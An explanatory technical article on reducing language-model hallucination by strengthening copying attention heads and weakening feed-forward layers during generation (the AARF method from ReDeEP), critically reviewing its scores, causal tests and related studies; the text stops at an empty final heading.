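# Amplifying attention and suppressing feed-forward layers during generation to reduce hallucination: benefits, side effects and cost

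## How a language model combines its context with what it has memorised

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token depends on two sources. One is the context, which is the text, and in some models the image, that a user or a surrounding program supplies. The other is parametric knowledge, which the model stores in its weights during training. Output that is false or that the context does not support is commonly called hallucination. Many remedies retrain the model or change its context. A smaller group alters only the computation during generation. Some of these methods strengthen attention heads, the components that carry information from the context. Others weaken feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of memorised facts. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) presents a hallucination detector and a method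 that does both, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN).

### Faithful answers and true answers

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) separates factuality hallucination, where the output disagrees with the world, from faithfulness hallucination, where the output contradicts, ignores or adds unsupported details to the supplied context. Researchers have not settled on one classification, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping schemes. A reported drop in "hallucination" therefore means little unless readers know which kind the researchers measured.

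*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives two examples which show that an answer faithful to the prompt can be either true or false. Argentina were men's football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match has memorised Argentina as the champion. If its prompt includes a report of the final, "Spain" is both faithful to the prompt and true, and "Argentina" is neither. In the other example, the prompt opens with "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks for Poland's capital. Answering "London" would be faithful but false, so the model has to contradict the prompt to give the true answer, Warsaw.

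Shifting a model towards its context corrects the answer when the context is right and the model's memory is wrong, but introduces an error when the reverse is true. The computations in the attention and feed-forward layers don't distinguish these cases, so the benefit depends on whether the context is reliable. Sun and colleagues restrict their study to accurate, relevant documents, where an answer that is faithful to the context will normally also be true.

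### Why a model can contradict an accurate document

Most of the text experiments use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the associations stored in them and the retrieved text can both influence the next token, and they may favour different tokens.

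A model can give a wrong answer even when its documents are accurate. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that recommended weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for 3D ultrasounds and weeks 24 to 30 for the best pictures. The model's answer gave the wider range for the best pictures. Both ranges come from the passage, so this looks more like a copying error than interference from memorised knowledge, and unfaithful answers may not all be caused by such knowledge. Across the corpus, answers added information with no basis in the documents far more often than they directly contradicted them.

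The literature gives different impressions of how often models answer from memory when it conflicts with the context. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, refers to studies in which models often fail to use context that contradicts their memory, and *Task Matters* (2025) found that such conflict lowered performance on every kind of task that needed knowledge. Yet in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models gave answers that matched a single supplied source between 94 and 100 per cent of the time.

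Experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues explain much of the spread. The researchers gave one-line false statements, like the one about Poland, to 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. On average, the models favoured the memorised answer 24 per cent of the time, and larger models did so more often. The rate ranged from 7 per cent for company headquarters to 58 per cent for official languages. Some of the low rates arose because the models had no memorised answer to compete with the context. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not identify who wrote the test books even without a misleading statement. Rephrasing the question alone changed the rate by as much as 95 percentage points in one model. When the researchers replaced the one-line statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the in-context answer became more likely in all 31 models.

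Retrieved documents usually resemble the fluent passage more than the bare statement, so in RAG the model probably follows its context most of the time and its memory in a minority of cases, though the size of that minority is hard to predict. If so, a correction applied to every token would mostly affect tokens that didn't need it.

According to Sun and colleagues, the failures happen because information that attention heads have picked up from the document gets lost on the way to the output, and because late feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge. Understanding either claim requires following a token through a single layer.

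### One layer, step by step

The models in question are transformers, stacks of layers with the same design. Llama 2 7B, on which Sun and colleagues did their main analysis, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each. For every token position the model keeps a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer $l$ updates the vector at position $i$ twice:

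$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\left(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

In layer $l$, each of the $H$ attention heads takes the vectors at positions up to and including $i$ as input and adds its output to the state $x_i^{l-1}$. The feed-forward layer (FFN) then takes only the resulting vector at position $i$ and adds its own output to it, and the sum passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

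Only attention moves information between positions. Whatever a retrieved document contributes to an answer must at some point have passed through a head.

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions:

$$\text{Attn}^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\; x_j^{l-1}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}, \qquad a_i^{l,h} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i^{l-1} W_Q^{l,h} \left(X_{\le i}^{l-1} W_K^{l,h}\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

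Here $d_h$ is the width of the head. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the attention weights $a$, which set how much each position contributes. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what the head reads from those positions and how it writes the result into the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two operations are separable. They also describe each head's contribution as independent of the other heads in its layer, since each head adds its own term. The algebra holds for any transformer of this kind, but the circuits they worked out in detail came from toy models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

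An engineer can amplify an attention head in two ways. The first is to raise its weights on context tokens. Because softmax weights sum to one, the head then draws more from the context and less from other positions. The second is to multiply the head's whole output, which keeps the proportions between positions the same but amplifies everything the head carries, including information that didn't come from the document. This second method makes most sense for copying heads, whose output raises the probability of the tokens they attend to.

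### What a feed-forward layer stores

The feed-forward layer also reduces to a weighted sum, this time over vectors fixed in training:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{d_m} m_u\, v_u, \qquad m_u = g(x \cdot k_u)$$

Each "key" vector $k_u$ responds to some pattern in the input. The activation function $g$ turns the match into a coefficient $m_u$, which sets how much of the "value" vector $v_u$ goes into the stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this interpretation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text with 4,096 such pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly shared words in the lower layers and more often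 topics, such as television shows, in the upper layers.

The values match the keys less closely. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token was the word that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. The link is therefore real, but it holds for only a small share of the memories and was almost absent in the ten lowest layers.

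Work by Geva and colleagues is usually cited as evidence that feed-forward layers hold a model's memorised knowledge, but it suggests that they store more than facts. One of the clearest examples was a memory that favoured "line" after "one ship of the", which is phrase completion. The study also found that a typical input activates 10 to 50 per cent of the memories in a layer, and that in at least 68 per cent of examples the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory in it. Halving the layer's output therefore halves hundreds of contributions at once, including those that support idioms and grammar.

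A second complication is that the coefficients $m_u$ depend on $x$, which already contains what the heads have added from the document when it reaches the feed-forward layer. Sun and colleagues accept this when they describe a hidden state as the result of querying parametric knowledge with the external context. Feed-forward output therefore depends on the context as well as competing with it, and suppressing that output may remove some of what the model has inferred from the document.

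### Normalisation and the logit lens

The update equations leave out normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues explain that modern models normalise the vector before it enters each block. Llama 2, for instance, divides it by its root mean square. Doubling the entire stream would therefore leave the next block's input unchanged, so a contribution's size matters only relative to everything else in the stream.

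Amplifying attention and suppressing feed-forward layers have overlapping effects, because scaling the stream to unit length makes the size of each part depend on the others. Suppose the stream consists of three perpendicular parts of length 1, one from attention, one from feed-forward layers and one from the original embedding. After scaling, each part measures 0.58. Halving the feed-forward part before scaling raises the attention part to 0.67. Doubling the attention part instead raises it to 0.82 and lowers the feed-forward part to 0.41. An experiment that applies both changes at once therefore cannot show how much each contributed.

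The same multiplier also has different effects at different depths. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of each block's output relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The ratio dropped sharply near the middle of the network, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers computed but did matter for the current prediction. Ten problems from one domain are a small sample, but the drop is due to the stream's growth, which follows from the additive design.

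The logit lens is a way to watch a prediction form. It takes the state after some intermediate layer, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix as though the network ended there, and reads off a distribution over next tokens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^l) = \text{Norm}(x^l)\, W_U$$

Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the scores of the memorised capital and the in-context capital at each layer. In every model family, the two scores diverged clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits the account of Sun and colleagues, in which late feed-forward layers cause hallucination, but does not prove it, because the competition between the two answers could be settled earlier in a form the lens cannot decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo,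 and hard to interpret even where it appeared to work, because layers may represent the same feature differently.

### Datasets and measures

RAGTruth, the corpus behind the ultrasound example, contains 17,790 responses from six 2023 models on three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Human annotators marked each unsupported or contradictory span and found at least one in 43 per cent of the responses, a rate specific to that generation of models. RAGTruth measures faithfulness to the source documents. Niu and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if the documents do not mention it, even when it may be true. Sun and colleagues added labelled responses from Llama 3 8B, which *LUMINA* (2025) reuses.

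Dolly (AC), where AC stands for "accurate context", is a set of summarisation, closed question-answering and information-extraction tasks. Sun and colleagues had three annotators check responses against that context, so Dolly (AC) also measures faithfulness.

Context recall (ConR) and memory recall (MemR) suit short answers. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use ConR to measure agreement with the supplied evidence and MemR to measure reliance on the model's own memorised answer, and combine them in a memorisation ratio, MemR / (MemR + ConR). The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can improve even when fewer answers agree with the document. For example, if ConR fell from 60 to 40 per cent and MemR fell from 20 to 5, the ratio would improve from 25 to 11 per cent.

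Vision-language models receive an image as a sequence of tokens alongside the text. Two tests are often used to measure how faithful their output is to the image. POPE uses yes/no questions about whether particular objects appear in the image, including some that do not, and reports accuracy and related scores. CHAIR measures the share of objects mentioned in free-form captions that are not in the image, or the share of captions that mention at least one such object. A model can lower its CHAIR score by describing less, so careful studies also report recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

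Researchers often evaluate longer answers by pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two answers to the same query and picks the better one. This produces a win rate, which does not measure how many hallucinations either system produced. Details of the prompt can also bias the result. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the query, the documents and both answers, and told it to choose the more "truthful" one, with ties discouraged. Their template puts AARF's answer first and labels the two answers "AARF" and "Baseline", which identifies the one from the new method.

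## Finding the attention heads and feed-forward layers linked to hallucination

AARF strengthens a few attention heads and weakens a few feed-forward layers. To choose them, Sun and colleagues looked for heads and layers in the chat version of Llama 2 7B that behaved differently between truthful and hallucinated responses. The responses came from the training portion of RAGTruth, where annotators had labeled them for faithfulness to the documents.

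### A score for attention heads

When the model generates token $n$, head $h$ in layer $l$ gives an attention weight to every token of the retrieved document. The *external context score* takes the 10 per cent of document tokens with the highest weights, averages their final-layer states, and measures how similar that average is to the final-layer state of the generated token:

$$\text{ECS}^{l,h}(n) = \cos\left(\bar{x}_S,\; x_n^{L}\right), \qquad \bar{x}_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} x_j^{L}$$

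Here $S$ is the set of document tokens selected for that head, and $L$ is the last layer. The result is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Averaging this similarity over all generated tokens gives the score for a whole response.

A low score may mean that the head attended to the wrong part of the document, or that it attended to the right part but the model's output did not reflect it. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because a head affects the score only through the tokens it selects, not through what it writes into the residual stream. Two heads that select the same tokens therefore get the same score, even if only one influences the answer.

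### A score for feed-forward layers

The *parametric knowledge score* compares the model's prediction just before a feed-forward layer with its prediction just after. The logit lens turns both states into distributions over the vocabulary, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart they are:

$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l} = \text{JSD}\left(q(x_n^{\text{mid},l}) \,\|\, q(x_n^{l})\right), \qquad q(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\text{LogitLens}(x)\right)$$

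For two distributions $p$ and $r$ with average $m$, the divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, r) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{m_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t r_t \ln\frac{r_t}{m_t}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when they have no token in common.

The divergence is symmetric, so the score measures how much a layer changed the prediction but not in which direction. Suppose a document reports that Spain won the 2026 World Cup final. A layer that shifts probability from "Spain" to the memorised "Argentina" gets the same score as one that makes the exact reverse change and so corrects the answer. Calling this quantity "parametric knowledge" also assumes that everything a feed-forward layer adds comes from memory, although these layers also supply grammar and process what the attention heads have retrieved from the document. Sun and colleagues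 describe both scores as proxies that may not be exact.

In *SEReDeEP*, Wang (2025) accepts the division into context and memory but objects that the scores depend on wording. Two answers with the same meaning can receive hallucination scores that differ by more than 50 per cent. Wang replaces both scores with estimates of semantic entropy, which is uncertainty about meanings rather than words, and reports that this improves accuracy by 3 to 10 per cent over the original detector.

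### Identifying copying heads

Elhage and colleagues had proposed a test for copying that needs only the model's weights. For each head, they multiply four matrices:

$$M = W_E\, W_V\, W_O\, W_U$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. The entry $a_{ij}$ of $M$ is how much attending to token $i$ raises the logit of token $j$. A positive eigenvalue means attending to some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to copy.

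Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which gives $M$ about a billion entries. Sun and colleagues considered the eigenvalues too expensive to compute and estimated their signs in three steps:

1. They computed the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. A positive trace suggests that positive eigenvalues predominate.
2. They applied the Gershgorin circle theorem, which places every eigenvalue inside at least one disk in the complex plane. Disk $i$ has its centre at $a_{ii}$ and the radius $R_i = \sum_{j \neq i} |a_{ij}|$. They collected boundary points from all the disks and counted the outliers, meaning points more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data.
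3. They ranked the heads by how few outliers they had and by the absolute size of the trace, and added the two ranks to get the *copying-head score*.

The estimate is rough because the trace sums the eigenvalues instead of counting how many are positive. For example, the eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 give a trace of 7, although three of the four are negative. Using the absolute value also ranks a head with a strongly negative trace, which lowers the probability of the tokens it attends to, as high as a head that copies strongly.

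The shortcut may also have been unnecessary. Each head in Llama 2 7B passes everything through 128 dimensions, so $M$ has at most 128 non-zero eigenvalues. These are the same as the non-zero eigenvalues of $W_O W_U W_E W_V$, a 128 × 128 matrix small enough for a computer to find them exactly in moments.

### What the scores showed

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average external context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model makes less use of the document when it hallucinates. They are probably right, but the 1,006 heads are not independent evidence. For each token, all 1,024 scores use the same final-layer state and draw on the same document, so they tend to rise and fall together. A response that stays close to its source would raise nearly all of them, so a higher score on truthful responses is weak evidence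 that a particular head matters.

Across heads, the copying-head score had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap between truthful and hallucinated responses, and of 0.46 with how closely a head's context score tracked the annotators' labels. Copying therefore accounts for about 17 and 21 per cent of the variation in these two measures (the squared correlations). Heads whose scores track hallucination are more likely than others to be copying heads, but most of the variation between heads has some other source.

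Among feed-forward layers, the later ones changed the prediction more in hallucinated responses, and their scores correlated positively with the hallucination labels. Sun and colleagues called the late layers with strong correlations "Knowledge FFNs", a name based on that correlation rather than on any test of what the layers store.

The finding about feed-forward layers also transferred poorly to a newer model. On RAGTruth, the parametric knowledge score alone correlated with the labels at 0.33 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.11 in Llama 3 8B, while the external context score correlated at 0.38 and 0.43. When Sun and colleagues searched for the best set of layers for their token-level detector, they kept 10 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and 30 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, so the Llama 3 set was not limited to late layers.

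Another comparison raises doubts about what the parametric knowledge score measures. Sun and colleagues selected truthful responses to questions that the model could also answer correctly without documents, as judged by GPT-4o. Although the model had memorised relevant knowledge in these cases, its feed-forward layers scored lower than in the hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues take this as further evidence that hallucination comes from adding too much memorised knowledge. The score may instead reflect how uncertain the prediction still is. If the earlier layers already strongly predict a token that both the document and memory support, a late feed-forward layer has little left to change. High scores would then accompany hallucination because the model is uncertain, whether or not memory is the cause.

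### Testing for causes

Correlations cannot show that these heads and layers cause hallucination, so Sun and colleagues also interfered with them. They took the 32 heads with the highest copying-head scores, replaced their attention scores with random draws from a standard normal distribution, and applied the softmax as usual, so that the heads attended more or less at random. In a separate run, they multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward layers most related to hallucination.

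For comparison, they gave the same treatment to matched controls. Each copying head had a neighbouring head from the same layer as its control, and each feed-forward layer had one from an adjacent layer. The measure was the change in negative log-likelihood, a loss that rises as the model gives lower probability to a text, on responses that annotators had marked as truthful:

$$\Delta\text{NLL} = -\sum_t \ln p_{\text{after}}(r_t) + \sum_t \ln p_{\text{before}}(r_t)$$

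Here $r_t$ is token $t$ of the truthful response. The loss rose significantly more for the copying heads and the selected feed-forward layers than for their controls.

This shows that the selected components matter for producing truthful responses. It doesn't show that AARF's changes help, because AARF does the opposite, amplifying the heads and suppressing the layers. The loss might be lowest when every component has its normal strength, in which case a change in either direction would do harm. A factor of ten is also far outside the normal range. After normalisation, a feed-forward output ten times too large dominates the residual stream, and the truthful response would become less likely whatever the layer stores. Some layers also write larger vectors than their neighbours, especially near the end of the network, so adjacent layers are an imperfect control.

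In one test, Sun and colleagues reduced the feed-forward contribution, as AARF does, by removing a single feed-forward layer from Llama 2 7B. They used 1,000 examples and three question-answering datasets to measure "parametric knowledge bias", which is higher when memorised answers have more influence.

| Feed-forward layer removed | HotpotQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44% | 5.10% | 4.45% |
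| 1st | 1.33% | 3.30% | no value |
| 16th | −1.61% | 2.18% | 2.16% |
| 32nd (last) | 0.52% | 1.24% | 2.55% |

Removing a feed-forward layer lowered the bias in every case that produced a value, which supports suppression better than the tenfold increase does. However, Sun and colleagues don't report whether the answers became more accurate, and a damaged model might also give fewer memorised answers. The missing value came from a division by zero, which may mean that the model gave too few usable answers without its first feed-forward layer. The effect also wasn't specific to the late layers. Removing the 16th layer, in the middle of the network, reduced the bias more than removing the last one on two of the three datasets.

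### Where the document's information gets lost

A low external context score might mean that the heads attended to the wrong passage. To check, Sun and colleagues took cases in which Llama 2 7B had hallucinated and split each document into short spans. They found the span that received the most attention while the model was generating the hallucinated words, and asked GPT-4o whether that span showed that the response conflicted with the document. The answer was yes in 77.5 per cent of cases. They concluded that the heads usually find the relevant passage and that the model loses the information afterwards.

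A second check used truthful answers to the same questions from other models. GPT-4o judged that the most-attended span contained relevant information from the truthful answer in 65.2 per cent of cases. The check excluded responses with above-average parametric knowledge scores, to limit the influence of memory. By this measure, the heads missed the useful passage in about a third of hallucinations, so inattention is still a substantial part of the problem.

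Both figures may also be too high. Sun and colleagues don't compare them with results for a randomly chosen span, which could easily share some information with a long truthful answer. The spans are coarse too. In the ultrasound example from RAGTruth, the recommended weeks and the weeks for the best pictures are in the same sentence, so a head that attended to the wrong range would probably still have counted as finding the right span.

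Sun and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the information gets lost because copy-suppression heads lower the probability of tokens that other heads have copied. They conclude that amplifying the output of copying heads should help, since these heads already attend to the right place.

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, also found that a model can attend to one answer and give another. They tested Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 on questions whose answer is a word or phrase in the supplied text. In some texts they replaced the true answer with a plausible one, such as "New York" for "Seattle" in a sentence about the location of the Space Needle, to make the models answer from the text. In others they replaced it with something implausible, such as a dash, to make the models answer from memory. Each model had a head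 that attended sharply to the answer's position, even when the model answered from memory.

The resemblance to ordinary hallucination is limited, because it is sensible for a model not to give a dash as the location of the Space Needle. But the study also includes interventions in the same direction as AARF's. When Basu and colleagues increased the attention weights on the answer's position, in the attention layers that matter most for using context, the models gave the answer from the text for 92 per cent of the questions they had answered from memory. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward layers that matter most for memory with their average values had the same effect for 68 per cent. Both halves of AARF's idea can therefore make a model rely more on its context, at least when the answer is short and the researchers know where it is.

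The 92 per cent figure also complicates Sun and colleagues' conclusion. At least one head was already attending to the answer, yet extra attention still changed the outcome. A head can evidently find the right passage without influencing the output enough, and raising attention weights can help even when the attention is already in the right place.

### Do attention and feed-forward layers divide the work?

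If attention heads carried only context and feed-forward layers only memory, strengthening the heads and weakening the layers would simply make a model rely more on context and less on memory. Basu and colleagues found some support for this division. They ran each of three models on a normal prompt and on one with the subject and answer changed, then copied the activation of one component at a time from the second run into the first. They counted a component as important if copying its activation made the original answer less likely. About ten heads were enough to account for answers from the text, while answers from memory involved more than thirty. In all three models, feed-forward layers mattered more for answers from memory than for answers from the text.

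The thirty heads show that attention is involved in recalling facts. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe recall as two steps. Early and middle feed-forward layers retrieve many facts about the subject, and later attention heads select the one that answers the question. They gave Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J about 80,000 prompts such as "The capital city of France is", with no document, so the study measures factuality.

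Yu and colleagues used the logit lens to read each feed-forward output at the subject. If the true answer never ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary, they attributed the error to retrieval. Otherwise they attributed it to selection by the attention heads. Selection accounted for 78 per cent of errors in Llama 2, 70 per cent in Pythia and 33 per cent in GPT-J. In the remaining cases the feed-forward layers supplied too little knowledge, the opposite of the fault Sun and colleagues describe. These are older models, and the layers at fault come earlier than those AARF mainly targets, but the results show that weakening feed-forward layers in general could add factual errors.

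In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained GPT-2 XL further on invented biographies, some of which disagreed on a single fact, such as the university a person attended. When they prompted the model for that fact, the competing answers appeared more strongly in the attention output than in the feed-forward output at every layer. Multiplying a head's whole output can therefore amplify a memorised fact along with information from the document. The result doesn't prove that heads store facts, since a head can pass on what a feed-forward layer retrieved at an earlier token.

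Feed-forward layers can also be essential for using context. When Basu and colleagues patched the last feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the average probability of the answer found in the text fell to about 10 per cent. They found no such layer in Vicuna or Phi-3, so whether suppressing late feed-forward layers is safe may depend on the model.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested the same question by removing components from a small, 26-layer Gemma model, using prompts that asked for capital cities. When the prompt contained a coherent passage supporting a false answer, removing almost any attention or feed-forward module made the memorised answer more likely. This condition was the most like retrieval-augmented generation, so modules of both kinds were helping the model follow the context there. However, the memorised answer had a probability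 of only 0.03 before any removal, and general damage to the model could also have raised it.

The same experiments show that a head's role can change with the prompt. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the in-context answer when that answer appeared in a single false sentence. When they repeated the test with coherent passages, removing two of the top four heads lowered the probability instead. Removing head 3 in layer 9, for example, raised it by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage, so the head supported the in-context answer only in the passage. Heads chosen using one kind of prompt may therefore be the wrong ones for another.

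*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), a study of citations, most directly challenges the idea that hallucination comes from too much feed-forward output. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote reports from up to 15 documents and gave a source number for each sentence. A larger Llama model judged whether each source supported its sentence, and its verdicts agreed substantially with those of human assessors. The final data contained 673 correct and 200 incorrect citations. Dassen and colleagues measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward layer added to the residual stream as the model wrote the source number. They found longer vectors for correct citations in both models, and interpret this as the model's memory confirming what the document says.

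This doesn't directly contradict the findings on RAGTruth, because a sentence can be true and supported by one of the documents but still carry the wrong source number. The length of a vector also isn't the same as its effect on the prediction, and nobody in this study changed the feed-forward output to test that effect. Dassen and colleagues show, however, that the original scores don't transfer well to this task. Their version of the two scores separated correct from incorrect citations in the 8B model only slightly better than chance, which they attribute partly to the logit lens. They also object that the external context score covers the whole prompt, but the published formula ranks only document tokens.

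The division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers is best treated as a tendency that varies with the model and the prompt. It gives some reason to expect AARF's two changes to favour the document on average, but not for every token.

Changes that help individually can cancel each other out when combined, because changes in early layers alter what later layers receive. Li and colleagues found heads whose individual removal made the memorised answer more likely when the model was given a coherent false passage. Removing the best one raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Ranking heads and layers by their separate correlations with hallucination, as Sun and colleagues do, cannot predict these interactions.

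## Raising attention and lowering feed-forward output together: the AARF method

AARF strengthens copying heads and weakens feed-forward layers at the same time, but only at tokens with a high hallucination score. The score comes from ReDeEP, the detector that Sun and colleagues built from the external context score and the parametric knowledge score. The detector serves as a gate, meant to avoid intervening at the many tokens where the model already follows its document.

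### The procedure

AARF needs a set of copying heads, $\mathcal{A}$, and a set of feed-forward layers, $\mathcal{F}$, both chosen in advance. At each token it works as follows:

1. The model runs as usual, while the detector computes the external context score $\mathcal{E}$ of every head in $\mathcal{A}$ and the parametric knowledge score $\mathcal{P}$ of every layer in $\mathcal{F}$.
2. The detector combines these into one hallucination score, $H_n$.
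3. If $H_n$ is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, the model keeps its normal prediction.
4. If $H_n$ is above $\tau$, AARF multiplies the output of every head in $\mathcal{A}$ by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1, and the output of every layer in $\mathcal{F}$ by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The model then produces the token from the altered prediction.

The hallucination score is a weighted difference:

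$$H_n = w_P \sum_{l \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{P}_n^{l} \;-\; w_E \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{A}} \mathcal{E}_n^{l,h}$$

The weights $w_P$ and $w_E$ are positive constants. The score is high when the chosen feed-forward layers change the prediction a lot and the chosen heads attend to document tokens that have little in common with the generated token. Because the context score uses the final-layer state, AARF can evaluate the gate only after a complete pass through the network. By then the model has already made its normal prediction, and AARF has to revise it.

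The formula seems to leave out a step, presumably one that rescales both scores to a common range. Sun and colleagues had to multiply the parametric knowledge scores by 100,000 to show them on a chart, whereas the context score is a cosine similarity, which can be as high as 1. If the detector subtracted the raw context score from the raw parametric score, the context score would dominate and the result would almost never exceed a threshold of zero or more. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the same two scores to choose layers in *CoDA*, a method that changes only attention, and they do normalise the scores. The range used for rescaling depends on the data, so a threshold tuned on one kind of document may not suit another.

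The gate's accuracy on single tokens is unknown. Sun and colleagues tested the detector on whole responses, averaging over the tokens in each. On RAGTruth, a randomly chosen hallucinated response scored higher than a randomly chosen truthful one 73 per cent of the time in Llama 2 7B, 82 per cent in Llama 2 13B and 75 per cent in Llama 3 8B. On Dolly (AC) the figures were between 67 and 72 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Averaging can hide many errors at individual tokens, which are what AARF acts on. A response with one wrong date may contain a hundred harmless words, any of which could trigger the gate. RAGTruth's span labels would allow a token-level test.

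The two sets of components also differ a lot in size. The detector's best settings for RAGTruth use 10 feed-forward layers and one attention head in Llama 2 7B, and 30 feed-forward layers and three heads in Llama 3 8B. If AARF uses the same sets, as the shared notation implies, it changes a tiny fraction of the heads and a large share of the feed-forward layers.

### Why AARF scales the output of a head

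AARF multiplies a head's whole output by $\alpha$ without changing how the head distributes its attention across tokens. Setting $\alpha = 2$ has the same effect as making the head's attention weights sum to 2 instead of 1.

This choice follows from the finding that the heads of Llama 2 7B had usually attended to a relevant passage even when the model hallucinated. If a head already gives 90 per cent of its attention to the right words, redirecting the other 10 per cent would raise those words' contribution by a ninth at most, but multiplying the head's output can raise it by any amount. If something later in the network cancels the copied information, a stronger signal is more likely to survive.

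The method has no remedy for a head that attends to the wrong words. Scaling then makes the wrong information louder.

### Direct contributions and the running model

Sun and colleagues describe the intervention as a change to the sum that produces the logits:

$$\text{logits} = \left( x_n^{0} + \sum_{l,h} \alpha^{l,h}\, \text{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l} \beta^{l}\, \text{FFN}^{l} \right) W_U$$

Here $x_n^0$ is the token's embedding, $\alpha^{l,h}$ equals $\alpha$ for the chosen heads and 1 for all others, and $\beta^l$ equals $\beta$ for the chosen layers and 1 for all others. The equation shows each component's direct contribution, which is what it adds to the final scores when every other component's output stays fixed. If the equation were taken literally, AARF could store all the outputs from the first pass and add them up again with new weights.

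Scaling a component inside a running model changes the input to every later layer, so those layers' attention weights and feed-forward coefficients change too. For example, suppose a copying head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Spain" and a later copy-suppression head, the kind Sun and colleagues suspect of losing the document's information, subtracts 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Doubling the copying head in the equation gives 2.0 − 0.7 = 1.3. In a running model, the suppression head would react to the stronger signal. If its output also doubled, the result would be 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6, less than half the predicted value. The equation could also underestimate the effect, because a later feed-forward layer may strengthen the copied information.

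AARF's changes to a flagged token's states can also affect later tokens at which the gate is off. Transformers usually cache the keys and values computed at each position so that later tokens can attend to them, and this cache includes those computed from the altered states.

The available evidence suggests that AARF does its scaling inside the model, but it is not conclusive. Sun and colleagues' released code includes a separate script for generating answers with AARF and installs its own copy of Transformers, the library that runs the model. This copy would make it easy to scale components during the forward pass, but the detector may need it just to read the states between attention and feed-forward layers. In a conference talk, Sun and colleagues divide mitigation into a "model side" and a "decoding side", and AARF evidently belongs to the first.

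On RAGTruth, the factors were 5 for the heads and 0.2 for the feed-forward layers, so Llama 3 8B would run 30 of its 32 feed-forward layers at a fifth of their normal strength at every flagged token. These layers also supply grammar and common phrases, so the resulting text would probably be incoherent. Yet AARF's answers won more comparisons than they lost. Perhaps the gate rarely switches on, or AARF changes fewer layers than the detector uses.

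### Two cases with opposite results

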